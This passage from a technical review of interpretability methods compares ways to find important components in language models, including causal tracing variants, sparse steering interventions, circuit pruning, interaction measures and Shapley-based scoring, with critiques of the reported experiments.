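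They also did not test attribution patching, another fast method. They argue that such methods would need substantial adaptation, since their designers mostly applied them to connections and judged them by how well a circuit reproduces the full model. But the basic attribution patching formula works for any differentiable measure and any component. The experiments show that PGB-CT is faster than exact patching on larger models, but without an attribution patching baseline, they don't show whether it is better than other methods that use similar compute.

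Yan and colleagues also describe no split, for any of their four main datasets, between the prompts that train the mask and those that score it. WinoBias comes with 130 separate test prompts, but they used only its development half, which earlier work had found more stable. On WinoGender, the algorithm fits 384 weights to 44 prompts for GPT-2 medium, so some of its lead over top-k may reflect quirks of those prompts. Greedy selection has the same problem, and its many comparisons give it even more opportunity to fit such quirks.

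### The dispute over DCM

Yan and colleagues also tried DCM on their own tasks and report that it consistently failed. It sometimes found sets nearly as good as those of PGB-CT, but only at certain sizes, so they could not make it meet a chosen size limit. They attribute the failure to DCM's penalty, which leaves too many weights near the middle of the range. Ten components with weights of 0.45 may have a large effect together, but a threshold of 0.5 removes all ten.

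Davies and colleagues had reported the opposite, that rounding usually made little difference. Part of the disagreement may come from the strength of the penalty. Yan and colleagues' plotted comparison runs DCM with λ = 0.00001, which is 3,000 times smaller than the original 0.03, though the two values are not directly comparable because Davies and colleagues optimised logit differences and Yan and colleagues a ratio of probabilities. But PGB-CT ran in the same comparison with λ₂ = 0.001. DCM uses an ℓ₀.₅ penalty. If this is the sum of the weights' square roots, it also tends to drive middling weights apart, but at a weight of 0.5 and these settings it does so about 280 times more weakly than PGB-CT's penalty.

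A stronger penalty would probably have produced cleaner masks and smaller sets, because DCM controls both with a single λ. PGB-CT has a separate setting for each, which is a practical advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that DCM's penalty has the wrong shape.

PGB-CT and DCM chose overlapping sets of components when they searched for about the same thing. Yan and colleagues ran PGB-CT on the variable-lookup task in LLaMA-13B, with multiplication and division included, and limited it to ten components. It chose eight heads and two MLP blocks. Five of those heads are also among the nine that DCM found (11.11, 12.7, 15.11, 15.25 and 18.18, where the first number is the layer). This is far more overlap than chance would produce, since the model has 1,600 heads. The other heads differ, and so do the MLP blocks, with PGB-CT choosing 5 and 6 and DCM choosing 27.

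For this experiment, Yan and colleagues treated each MLP block as one component, and heads made up most of the chosen set. When they put individual neurons and heads into the same pool, the algorithm chose almost only neurons, even for very small sets. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 neurons by their count and only 384 heads, and they found that the neurons' combined effect was much stronger. How important heads appear in a mixed search thus depends on how the experimenter divides up the model.

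### What the neuron scores measure

The largest numbers in favour of PGB-CT come from experiments on neurons. In the Professions dataset, the original prompts resemble "The nurse said that" and the alternate prompt is "The man said that". The score is again the proportional change in a ratio of probabilities, in this example "he" to "she". With at most 10% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, top-k scored 125 in 17 hours, while PGB-CT scored 68 million in about four minutes. With 15% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, PGB-CT scored 660 billion.

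PGB-CT doesn't win everywhere here either. With 2.5% of DistilGPT2's neurons, it scored 11.76 and top-k scored 14.86. A more serious problem is that the score is based on a ratio, so a score in the billions could come from a denominator close to zero. In the nurse example that Vig and colleagues worked through, the clean ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. A score of 660 billion would raise that ratio to about 92 billion, so even if the model gave "he" all the probability, "she" would have less than one chance in 90 billion. Changing the whole prompt from "nurse" to "man" produced a score of only 92.6.

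If a set of neurons only carried the gender information from one prompt to the other, patching it should have roughly the same effect as changing the prompt. A set can exceed that effect without damaging the model. Yan and colleagues observe that about half of a model's components raise the measure when patched and half lower it, so a set that includes only the first half can have a larger effect than all of them together. But a model that has practically ruled out "she" after "The nurse said that" is in a state that neither prompt would produce. The score would also rise if patching damaged the model so badly that both pronouns became unlikely, as long as "she" was affected more. Yan and colleagues report only the combined score. Reporting each pronoun's probability separately, and checking whether the patched model still writes normal text, would help distinguish a strong effect on bias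 from damage.

The scores look less extreme on a logarithmic scale. Adding 1 to a score gives the factor by which the ratio grew, and the natural logarithm of that factor is the shift in the logit difference between the two pronouns. This conversion is only approximate for an average over many prompts, because a few prompts with very large scores can dominate the average. The table shows the results for GPT-2 small.

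| Largest share of neurons | Top-k score | PGB-CT score | Top-k logit shift | PGB-CT logit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 30 | 48 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 85 | 146 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 127 | 1,320 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 15% | 141 | 8,655 | 5.0 | 9.1 |

Changing "nurse" to "man" shifts the logit difference by about 4.5, so top-k levels off near the effect of changing the prompt, while PGB-CT reaches twice that. Yan and colleagues describe the nearly exponential growth of their scores as a surprising non-linearity in the effect of neurons. In logits, the growth is nearly linear, with about 1.1 added for every 2.5% of the neurons up to 10%, and 0.9 after that. Neurons that each added a fixed amount to the logits would produce this pattern without interacting. The better sets may come mainly from choosing neurons that shift the logit difference in the same direction while other neurons are already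 patched.

The loss function barely rewards extreme scores. Raising the score from 100 to 660 billion lowers the first term by only 0.01, as much as 100 neurons add to the loss when λ₁ = 0.0001. For GPT-2 medium, the reported score is 68 million at the 5%, 10% and 15% limits, so raising the limit did not improve it.

Yan and colleagues also searched for neurons involved in factual recall, using 200 prompts from the CounterFact dataset. They define the score as the probability of the right answer before patching minus its probability afterwards, which cannot exceed 1. Yet the reported scores for GPT-2 small run up to 21,156. The experiment must have used some other measure, and until we know which, we can conclude only that PGB-CT beat top-k on it.

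### Adding to neurons instead of replacing their values

Accuracy on new prompts avoids both problems, because it cannot exceed 100% and damage to the model rarely improves it. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use it in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* to judge a related method for steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it behave in a chosen way. For example, the prompt "Q: loved, A:" doesn't show that the task is to translate the word into French. Adding ten worked examples would make that clear. Ernst and colleagues looked for a few neurons whose activations they could change to get the same effect without the examples.

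Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the output of each attention head, of which Qwen3-8B has 147,456. The method, Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), finds at most n of them in four steps:

1. For every neuron, subtract its average activation on prompts without examples from its average on prompts with ten examples. Call the difference $a'_i$.
2. Multiply each difference by the slope of the right answer's logit on prompts without examples. Start with the n neurons that have the largest products.
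3. Give each neuron a strength $s_i$, and adjust the strengths to make the right answer more probable, always allowing at most n of them to differ from zero. Neurons can enter and leave the set as the strengths change. Each run takes up to 50 steps, and the search runs ten times from different starting points.
4. On a new prompt, add $s_i a'_i$ to each chosen neuron at the last token.

The second step is attribution patching with a modified gradient. For instance, Ernst and colleagues replace the slope of an activation function at one point with the function's output divided by its input, which is less likely to vanish where the curve is flat. The third step considers the components together. The method enforces the size limit strictly throughout, so it needs no penalty to tune and no final rounding.

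Their small example shows why recomputing gradients captures interactions. Suppose a model multiplies two copies of an input x, so its output is x². One intervention adds δ₁ to the input before the model copies it, and another adds δ₂ to one of the copies. Their joint effect exceeds the sum of the single effects by δ₁δ₂. With x = 3, δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 2, the joint effect is 15, while gradients in the intact model predict 6 + 6 = 12. If the search applies δ₂ first and then recomputes the gradient, the prediction for δ₁ rises from 6 to 8 because it now includes the interaction, which brings the total to 14. The remaining error of 1 comes from the curvature of δ₁'s own effect.

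Ernst and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks, using half of each task's examples to find the neurons and the other half for testing. In six "abstractive" tasks, such as translation, the model has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt. In six "extractive" tasks, it has to pick the right word from a list. The table gives the average accuracy on test prompts with 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of the total in each model. The "First choice only" results use the neurons from the second step, all with the same strength.

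| Tasks and model | No intervention | First choice only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractive, Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 66% | 89% |
| Abstractive, Qwen3-8B | 4% | 53% | 87% |
| Abstractive, Gemma 3 4B | 1% | 72% | 86% |
| Extractive, Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 73% | 98% |
| Extractive, Qwen3-8B | 3% | 65% | 98% |
| Extractive, Gemma 3 4B | 12% | 74% | 96% |

The full method also beat function vectors, an earlier technique that adds a dense vector to the residual stream. Even at the best layer for each task, function vectors averaged between 33% and 63% on the two models where Ernst and colleagues could apply them.

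This is good evidence that the iterative stage helps on unseen prompts. It is less clear that it helps by choosing a better set of neurons, because the full method both replaces some neurons and gives each one its own strength, while the simpler version uses a single strength for all. Many of the final neurons were not among the first choices, but Ernst and colleagues did not test the first-choice neurons with individually adjusted strengths, a comparison that would separate the effects of the two changes. Their pair tests suggest that strengths matter. Among the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effects on English-to-French translation in Llama, some lowered the correct answer's logit, and the best strength varied considerably between neurons.

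The benefit is greatest for small sets. When Ernst and colleagues allowed several thousand neurons, the accuracy of the first choices on abstractive tasks rose to between 80% and 88%, compared with 89% or 90% for the full method. The gap remained larger on extractive tasks, at about 15 percentage points.

They also restricted the search to a single layer, a third of the way through the model. With 64 neurons or more, one layer was enough for effective steering. With fewer, sets spread over many layers were substantially more accurate. Searching only one layer therefore reduces accuracy when the researcher wants a very sparse set, but a search over many layers must account for neurons that change one another's inputs.

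DSI, however, adds an amount found by optimisation, whereas causal tracing inserts a value from another prompt. The resulting activation may lie outside the range the neuron ever reaches. Success therefore shows that the neurons can trigger translation, but not that the model uses them when it translates after ten ordinary examples. An experimenter could test that by supplying the ten examples, ablating the 64 neurons and seeing whether the accuracy falls.

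Some of the neurons may influence the output whatever the concept. In a second experiment, Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B to include particular concepts in its answers, using 256 neurons for each. Among 150 concepts that worked well, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets. They suggest that these neurons support processes that many concepts share. Nearly a third of each set may therefore be of little use to a researcher trying to locate one concept. The rest carried more specific information, since related concepts tended to have more neurons in common.

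### Masks that preserve a behaviour

A soft mask can also search for a sufficient set. The loss then measures how far the output differs from the full model's when everything outside the set is ablated. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) does this for connections between components. Each connection carries a mixture of its clean and corrupted values. Gradient descent adjusts these mixtures to minimise the KL divergence from the full model's output, while a penalty pushes the number of connections kept towards a target.

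To keep weights from staying near the middle, Edge Pruning adds random noise to each one during training, stretches the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips it to between 0 and 1. Many weights then land exactly on 0 or 1, so the search is already testing nearly complete removals before the final rounding.

Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier work evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them, and they kept separate training, validation and test sets. They compared their method with ACDC, which prunes connections one at a time, and with EAP, which ranks connections using gradients. The task was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 30 sentence templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of the connections.

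| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A model that chose randomly between the two names would score 0.69, so only the learned circuit did better than chance. On simpler tasks, the three methods were closer. ACDC did much better than EAP here. Syed and colleagues had found the reverse, but they scored the recovery of known circuits, while Bhaskar and colleagues measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's output. The comparison also used plain EAP, not EAP-IG.

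Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model with 3.9 million connections. Using 32 high-end GPUs, it found 1,041 connections that gave 79.25% accuracy on logic expressions, compared with 82% for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use a mask that keeps a component if a learned number is above zero and otherwise replaces it with its average value, so no component is partly removed. This on-off switch has no useful slope, so they use the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass. The loss combines task error and circuit size.

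They applied this to small models trained on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One, which determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Keeping only a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, and ablating only that circuit severely impaired it. These results are stronger support than a high joint effect alone, but they come from models designed to have simple circuits, which Gao and colleagues say are extremely inefficient to train. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the computations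 of the models they come from.

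## How large the interactions are and when a ranking can be trusted

If components interact little, ranking them by their single effects is enough, and the extra compute for a greedy search or a soft mask brings almost no benefit. For a long time, the main evidence of interaction was a handful of surprising knockout results. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define an interaction that can be measured for each component, and they measure it in several models and tasks.

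### An interaction from four runs

Noising and denoising a component M involve four runs of the model. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and Y the output measure, such as the logit difference.

| Input to the model | Value of M | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Y(a) |
| Clean | Corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Corrupted | Clean | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(a′) |

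Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect of M the natural indirect effect (NIE) and its denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The difference between them is the interaction, INT:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

so that NIE = PIE + INT. The terminology can mislead, because Judea Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" is the quantity that these authors call PIE.

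Both effects come from the same change to M, and only the state of the rest of the model differs. INT is therefore the extra contribution that M makes when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past every component, and later non-linear steps combine that information with M's output.

INT can be almost as large as the effect itself. L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) is one of the three name movers in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged its effects over 1,000 prompt pairs, in which each corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. Restoring the head's clean value in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294:

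$$0.294 = 2.575 - 2.281$$

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Both ranks are correct. The head can supply much of the right answer by itself, but noising it in the intact model has little effect because other components compensate for most of the damage.

Measuring INT for every head only doubles the number of runs needed to rank heads by noising alone, from 145 to 290 per prompt pair in GPT-2 small.

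### Why similar prompts hide interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on INT. Let Ψ be the output as a function of the residual stream at the point where M writes to it. Changing the prompt shifts M's contribution by $\delta_M$, and shifts everything that reaches that point by another route by $\delta_B$. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

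The four runs form the corners of a parallelogram, and $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ averaged over it. The maximum is the strongest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. INT can be large only if the change of prompt moves both the component and the rest of the stream a lot, and the later layers respond nonlinearly to these movements. If the later layers respond linearly, the two contributions add and INT is zero.

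The OR-gate neuron σ(6a + 6b − 3) illustrates the effect of distance. If the corrupted prompt moves both inputs from 1 to 0, the interaction for either input is

$$1.000 - 0.953 - 0.953 + 0.047 \approx -0.86$$

If the corrupted prompt moves them only from 1 to 0.9, the interaction is less than 0.0001 in size. The neuron is the same in both cases, so a small INT may reflect similar prompts rather than independent components. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched values of six heads gradually from clean to corrupted, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

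This probably explains an early result that favoured ranking. Vig and colleagues, whose framework assumed no interaction, found that noising and denoising attention heads had nearly the same effects on WinoBias. Their prompts differed in only one pronoun.

Tests of search methods can also hide interactions. Researchers often check these methods on transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into a model's weights, so the correct circuit is known. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and the contributions mostly add. Of 129 such programs in a public collection, 99 had no INT above 0.00001 for any component or input. Even in the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Recovering these circuits perfectly is therefore only weak evidence that a method can handle interactions.

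### From one component to a set

INT describes one component against the rest of the model. Predicting the joint effect of a set C also requires the interactions among its members, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call cross-interactions, or xINT:

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

Here Y(C) is the output of the clean run with every member of C corrupted. For a pair, xINT is the joint effect minus the two single effects. This difference is the interaction in the set problem. For three components, the formula has three single effects, three pair terms and one term for what the pairs leave unexplained. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit would need 67,108,837 cross-interaction terms.

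The signs of INT and xINT are easy to confuse. INT is positive if a component contributes more while the rest of the model is clean. xINT is positive for a pair if each component contributes more once the other is gone. INT and xINT therefore have opposite signs in a simple AND or OR gate.

| Gate | NIE of A | PIE of A | INT of A | xINT of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
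| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Any two of three | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The last row shows that INT can miss interactions. Each of the three components has an INT of zero, but corrupting any two of them destroys the behaviour. Noising and denoising can therefore agree even when the components in a set interact.

Cross-interactions also occur between MLP blocks. In the Greater-Than task, a model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour endings above 32. Ablating MLP block 1 of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate drops.

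Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they ablated whole groups of heads on the indirect-object task. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating all the heads had the smaller effect on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52.

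The 118 outside heads help while the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name once it is ablated. Some of this may come from the experiment, because after the 26 heads take corrupted values, the others recompute from a mixture of two prompts that no real text would produce. Whatever the cause, adding components to an ablated set can reduce its effect, which violates a condition of the guarantee for greedy search.

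### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by noising and by denoising, then compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.996 |
| Indirect objects, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
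| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| Indirect objects, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The corrupted prompts in the first row change a single word between singular and plural. Some larger models had much lower correlations. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for indirect objects with three unrelated names, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for Greater-Than.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for a researcher who only wants the top-ranked heads. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, and most heads have almost no effect on a given task. Reordering a hundred of those heads lowers the correlation without changing which heads the researcher would select. The lists of individual heads are therefore more informative than the correlations.

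Rankings can also correlate highly because the chosen prompts suppress interactions, which hides the components that interact. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, the two rankings for indirect objects nearly agree, but the noising ranking leaves all four induction heads out of its top 26. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so heads that detect the repeat do much the same thing in each. When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, it has no repeat, and one of these induction heads moves up to second place.

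### The indirect-object heads measured again

The table shows eight heads from the circuit, with their ranks among all 144 heads. The rankings use signed effects, so heads that hurt the right answer come last.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
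| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising undervalues the heads that write the answer. L9H6 is the second most helpful head by denoising, but removing it from the intact model raises the logit difference, so it ranks among the three most harmful heads by noising. Ranking heads by the absolute size of the noising effect, ignoring sign, would place it ninth.

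Denoising undervalues the heads that prepare the answer. L8H6 ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising. Such heads help later heads choose between "John" and "Mary". The corrupted prompt contains neither name, so restoring their signal about the repeated name can't help a name mover copy "Mary".

Taking the top 26 heads by noising recovers 19 of the circuit's 26, while denoising recovers 14. Together the two lists include 23. The other three are the two negative name movers and the backup head L11H2, which all lower the right answer's lead by at least 0.35 under both noising and denoising. Looking at both ends of both rankings therefore finds every head in the circuit, but it also adds at least 12 heads from outside the circuit to the shortlist, which joint tests would have to sort out. This is only one circuit, and its discoverers chose some of its heads with an arbitrary cut-off.

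The new measurements complicate the account of the backup name movers. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight behaved like name movers, and all four have a negative INT. If this came from redundancy with the name movers, ablating the three name movers should increase the four heads' noising effects. Only L10H6's effect grew noticeably, by 0.10. The effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 each changed by less than 0.02.

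Some backups that behave less like name movers responded more. The effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 switched from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. However, the two studies' results are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the logits and replaced outputs with averages, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and used values from single prompts. The three heads may still write more to the output when the name movers are missing, with later components cancelling the increase.

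A head's INT does not show which other components the head depends on. INT is mostly positive for S-inhibition heads, for the heads that detect repeats, and for negative name movers. But xINT is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous token, duplicate token or induction head, as expected if one feeds the other. It is positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover. For example, L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 when L8H6 is removed. The positive sign here means that L10H7 does less harm without L8H6, not that either head is a backup for the other.

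### What a ranking loses in practice

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured the name movers and their backups as groups. Noising all the backups together had an effect of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for all the name movers, the reverse of the order their names suggest. The researchers then held some later components at their clean values so that these could not compensate. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, averaged over many choices of which components to hold.

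They also built JuntaLearner, a method for learning sets of heads. It gives every head an adjustable score, draws random sets that favour high-scoring heads, and measures how much damage ablating each set does. Gradient descent raises the scores of heads in the sets whose ablation is damaging. The sets start large to expose backup heads, then shrink during training to separate the useful members from the rest.

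The researchers tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table averages two measures over the 15 model-task combinations. "Damage" is the share of the behaviour that ablating the top heads destroys, and "kept" is the share that survives when everything else is ablated. Both measures give extra weight to small sets.

| Method | Damage | Kept |
|---|---|---|
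| JuntaLearner, settings tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Exact noising, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Exact noising, ranked by size | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| EAP, ranked by signed score | 0.56 | 0.53 |

With one setting per model, the learned sets were hardly better than a ranking of signed single effects. The tuned version did somewhat better, but the researchers chose its settings using the same scores they report, which biases the comparison in its favour. Keeping the sign of each effect mattered much more than joint training. A ranking by absolute size mixes heads that help with heads that hurt, so it is useful for listing everything involved but not for choosing heads to ablate together.

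This is the best evidence so far for simple ranking, and it comes from researchers who expected interactions to matter. Large interactions don't necessarily change which heads belong near the top of the ranking. Training on sets gave better results than training the same method on single heads, so joint information helped the learner. But exact single patches reached nearly the same quality without it. The comparison can't rule out better sets that both methods missed.

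Ranking loses its speed advantage in larger models. On the two smaller models, exact noising was two to eight times faster than JuntaLearner, but on the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B it took 97 minutes, while JuntaLearner took about 15.

### Averaging over every state of the model

A single score can include interactions if the experimenter averages a component's effect over many states of the model. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, does this in a principled way. Put the N components in a random order and add them to the model one by one. The Shapley value of component i is its average contribution at the moment it joins:

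$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here v(S) is the output when only the components in S are working. The values of all components add up exactly to the difference between the output with every component working and the output with none working.

In the five-component example, A and B share an effect of 3, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. C has a value of 2, and D and E, which back each other up, have values of 3 each. These values match the scores from patching each component with probability one half. D and E ranked last when the probability was 10%, but the Shapley value averages over all probabilities, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose one.

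The top two components in a Shapley ranking are D and E, which are also the best pair. With a size limit of 3, the ranking adds C, for a joint effect of 8, although adding A instead would give 9. A and B split the credit for the same effect, so each has a lower Shapley value than C. Shapley values also can't distinguish types of interaction, since each input of a two-input gate has a value of 0.5 whether the gate is AND or OR.

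Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every subset, about $2 \times 10^{43}$ tests for 144 heads, so researchers estimate the values by sampling. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used sampling to score the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, and concentrated their tests on the filters most likely to rank highest. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed the classifier's accuracy.

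Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for heads that harm XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. They removed heads in random orders, stopping each sequence when half were gone. They also stopped testing a head once the samples made it unlikely to be harmful. Removing the four to nine heads with clearly negative Shapley values improved accuracy on a test of logical inference by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points in all 15 languages.

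Choosing the same number of heads to remove by the size of their gradients never gave a better result, and in Greek it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. But as Held and Yang point out, a gradient's size doesn't show whether a head helps or hurts. The Shapley values may have done better because they have signs, as signed noising did compared with unsigned noising, rather than because they include interactions.

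Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, scored the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight experts, which are alternative processing blocks, and a routing network sends each token to some of them. They computed the scores on simple arithmetic and tested the resulting ranking on grade-school word problems, which the full model answered with about 65% accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, while removing the 40 highest-ranked reduced it to zero.

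In one layer, removing the single dominant expert lowered average accuracy on the simpler tasks by 16%, but removing the other seven experts together had little effect. Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy. The seven are not just backing one another up, because removing them all would then have lowered accuracy. They could still be partial backups for the dominant expert, which would explain why most of the accuracy remains without it.

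Shapley values can be computed exactly when there are few parts to score. *Circuit Fingerprints (2026)* treats a single head as a game with three players: the query, the key and the value (the content the head moves). Eight combinations of clean and corrupted inputs are enough to compute their exact Shapley values.

### Recovering a few interactions

Estimating interactions separately would distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate. There are $2^n$ possible groups of n components, but the problem becomes manageable if only a few groups matter. *SPEX* (2025) relies on this assumption. It uses a Fourier transform, which converts the outputs f(S) for every set S of working components into one coefficient for every group T:

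$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

For the two gates, the coefficients are:

| Gate | F(A) | F(B) | F(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| OR | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The gates have identical single coefficients, just as they had identical Shapley values, but their pair coefficients have opposite signs. Cross-interactions also distinguish the gates, but they are harder to estimate for large groups. The xINT of ten components adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small errors build up. SPEX uses the Fourier transform because it keeps small errors small.

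With 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of them, out of more than 79 million possible groups. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that if a large group interacts, some of its smaller subgroups probably do too. It runs the model on random subsets and fits gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest, about 200 in tests on text and images.

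Backup pairs satisfy this assumption even if neither member has an effect in the intact model, because each member's single coefficient averages over states in which the other is missing. The assumption fails for components that help in some states and hurt equally in others, because their average effect is zero. The trees performed poorly in simulations with interactions that lacked smaller subgroups. Butler and colleagues checked the assumption directly on words and image patches, so the support for attention heads is indirect and comes from how well the method works.

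They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 231 multiple-choice questions about US history, using 120 to fit the method and the rest to evaluate it. They took three neighbouring layers (96 heads) at a time and measured accuracy for 5,000 random subsets of heads. For each subset, they set the outputs of all other heads to zero and scaled up the outputs of the heads in the subset to compensate. They then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep.

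ProxySPEX selected better sets of heads to keep than LASSO, a regression with one weight per head and no interactions. Its sets were also better than the best of 5,000 random subsets. Both results held in early, middle and late layers and for every reported set size. ProxySPEX and LASSO used the same 5,000 measurements, so the advantage over LASSO comes from modelling interactions, not from extra data. This is more direct evidence for joint effects than most comparisons of search methods provide.

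The interactions were stronger in the later layers, mainly between heads in the same layer. These heads work in parallel, and Heimersheim and Nanda expect backup between such heads. But a random subset removes about half of the 96 heads, and interactions in such a damaged model may differ from those that matter when a researcher ablates only ten heads. The test set is also small, so each question is worth 0.9 percentage points. The experiment can't detect a backup ten layers away. Collecting the 5,000 measurements took about two and a half hours on one high-end GPU.

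### Interaction as a diagnostic

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting INT alongside the effects rather than removing it from the scores. Ranking by PIE would remove it but lose most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Epidemiologists also report interactions when a cause works differently in different people. One study the paper cites linked alcohol to more infections with a stomach bacterium in younger people and fewer in older ones, a difference that an average over both groups would have hidden.

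A large INT means that a component's score depends heavily on the state of the model. A negative INT with a large PIE suggests that other components compensate for its loss, as with L9H9. A positive INT with a PIE near zero suggests that the component's effect depends on other components working, as with L5H5. These are the components to include in joint tests before trusting their ranks.

INT was easier to interpret in GPT-2 small than it would be in most models, because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads by function and INT was mostly consistent within each group. If a model spreads a function over many components, each INT may mix several relationships. Even in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts was larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, so a head's place in the ranking may not describe what it does on a particular prompt.

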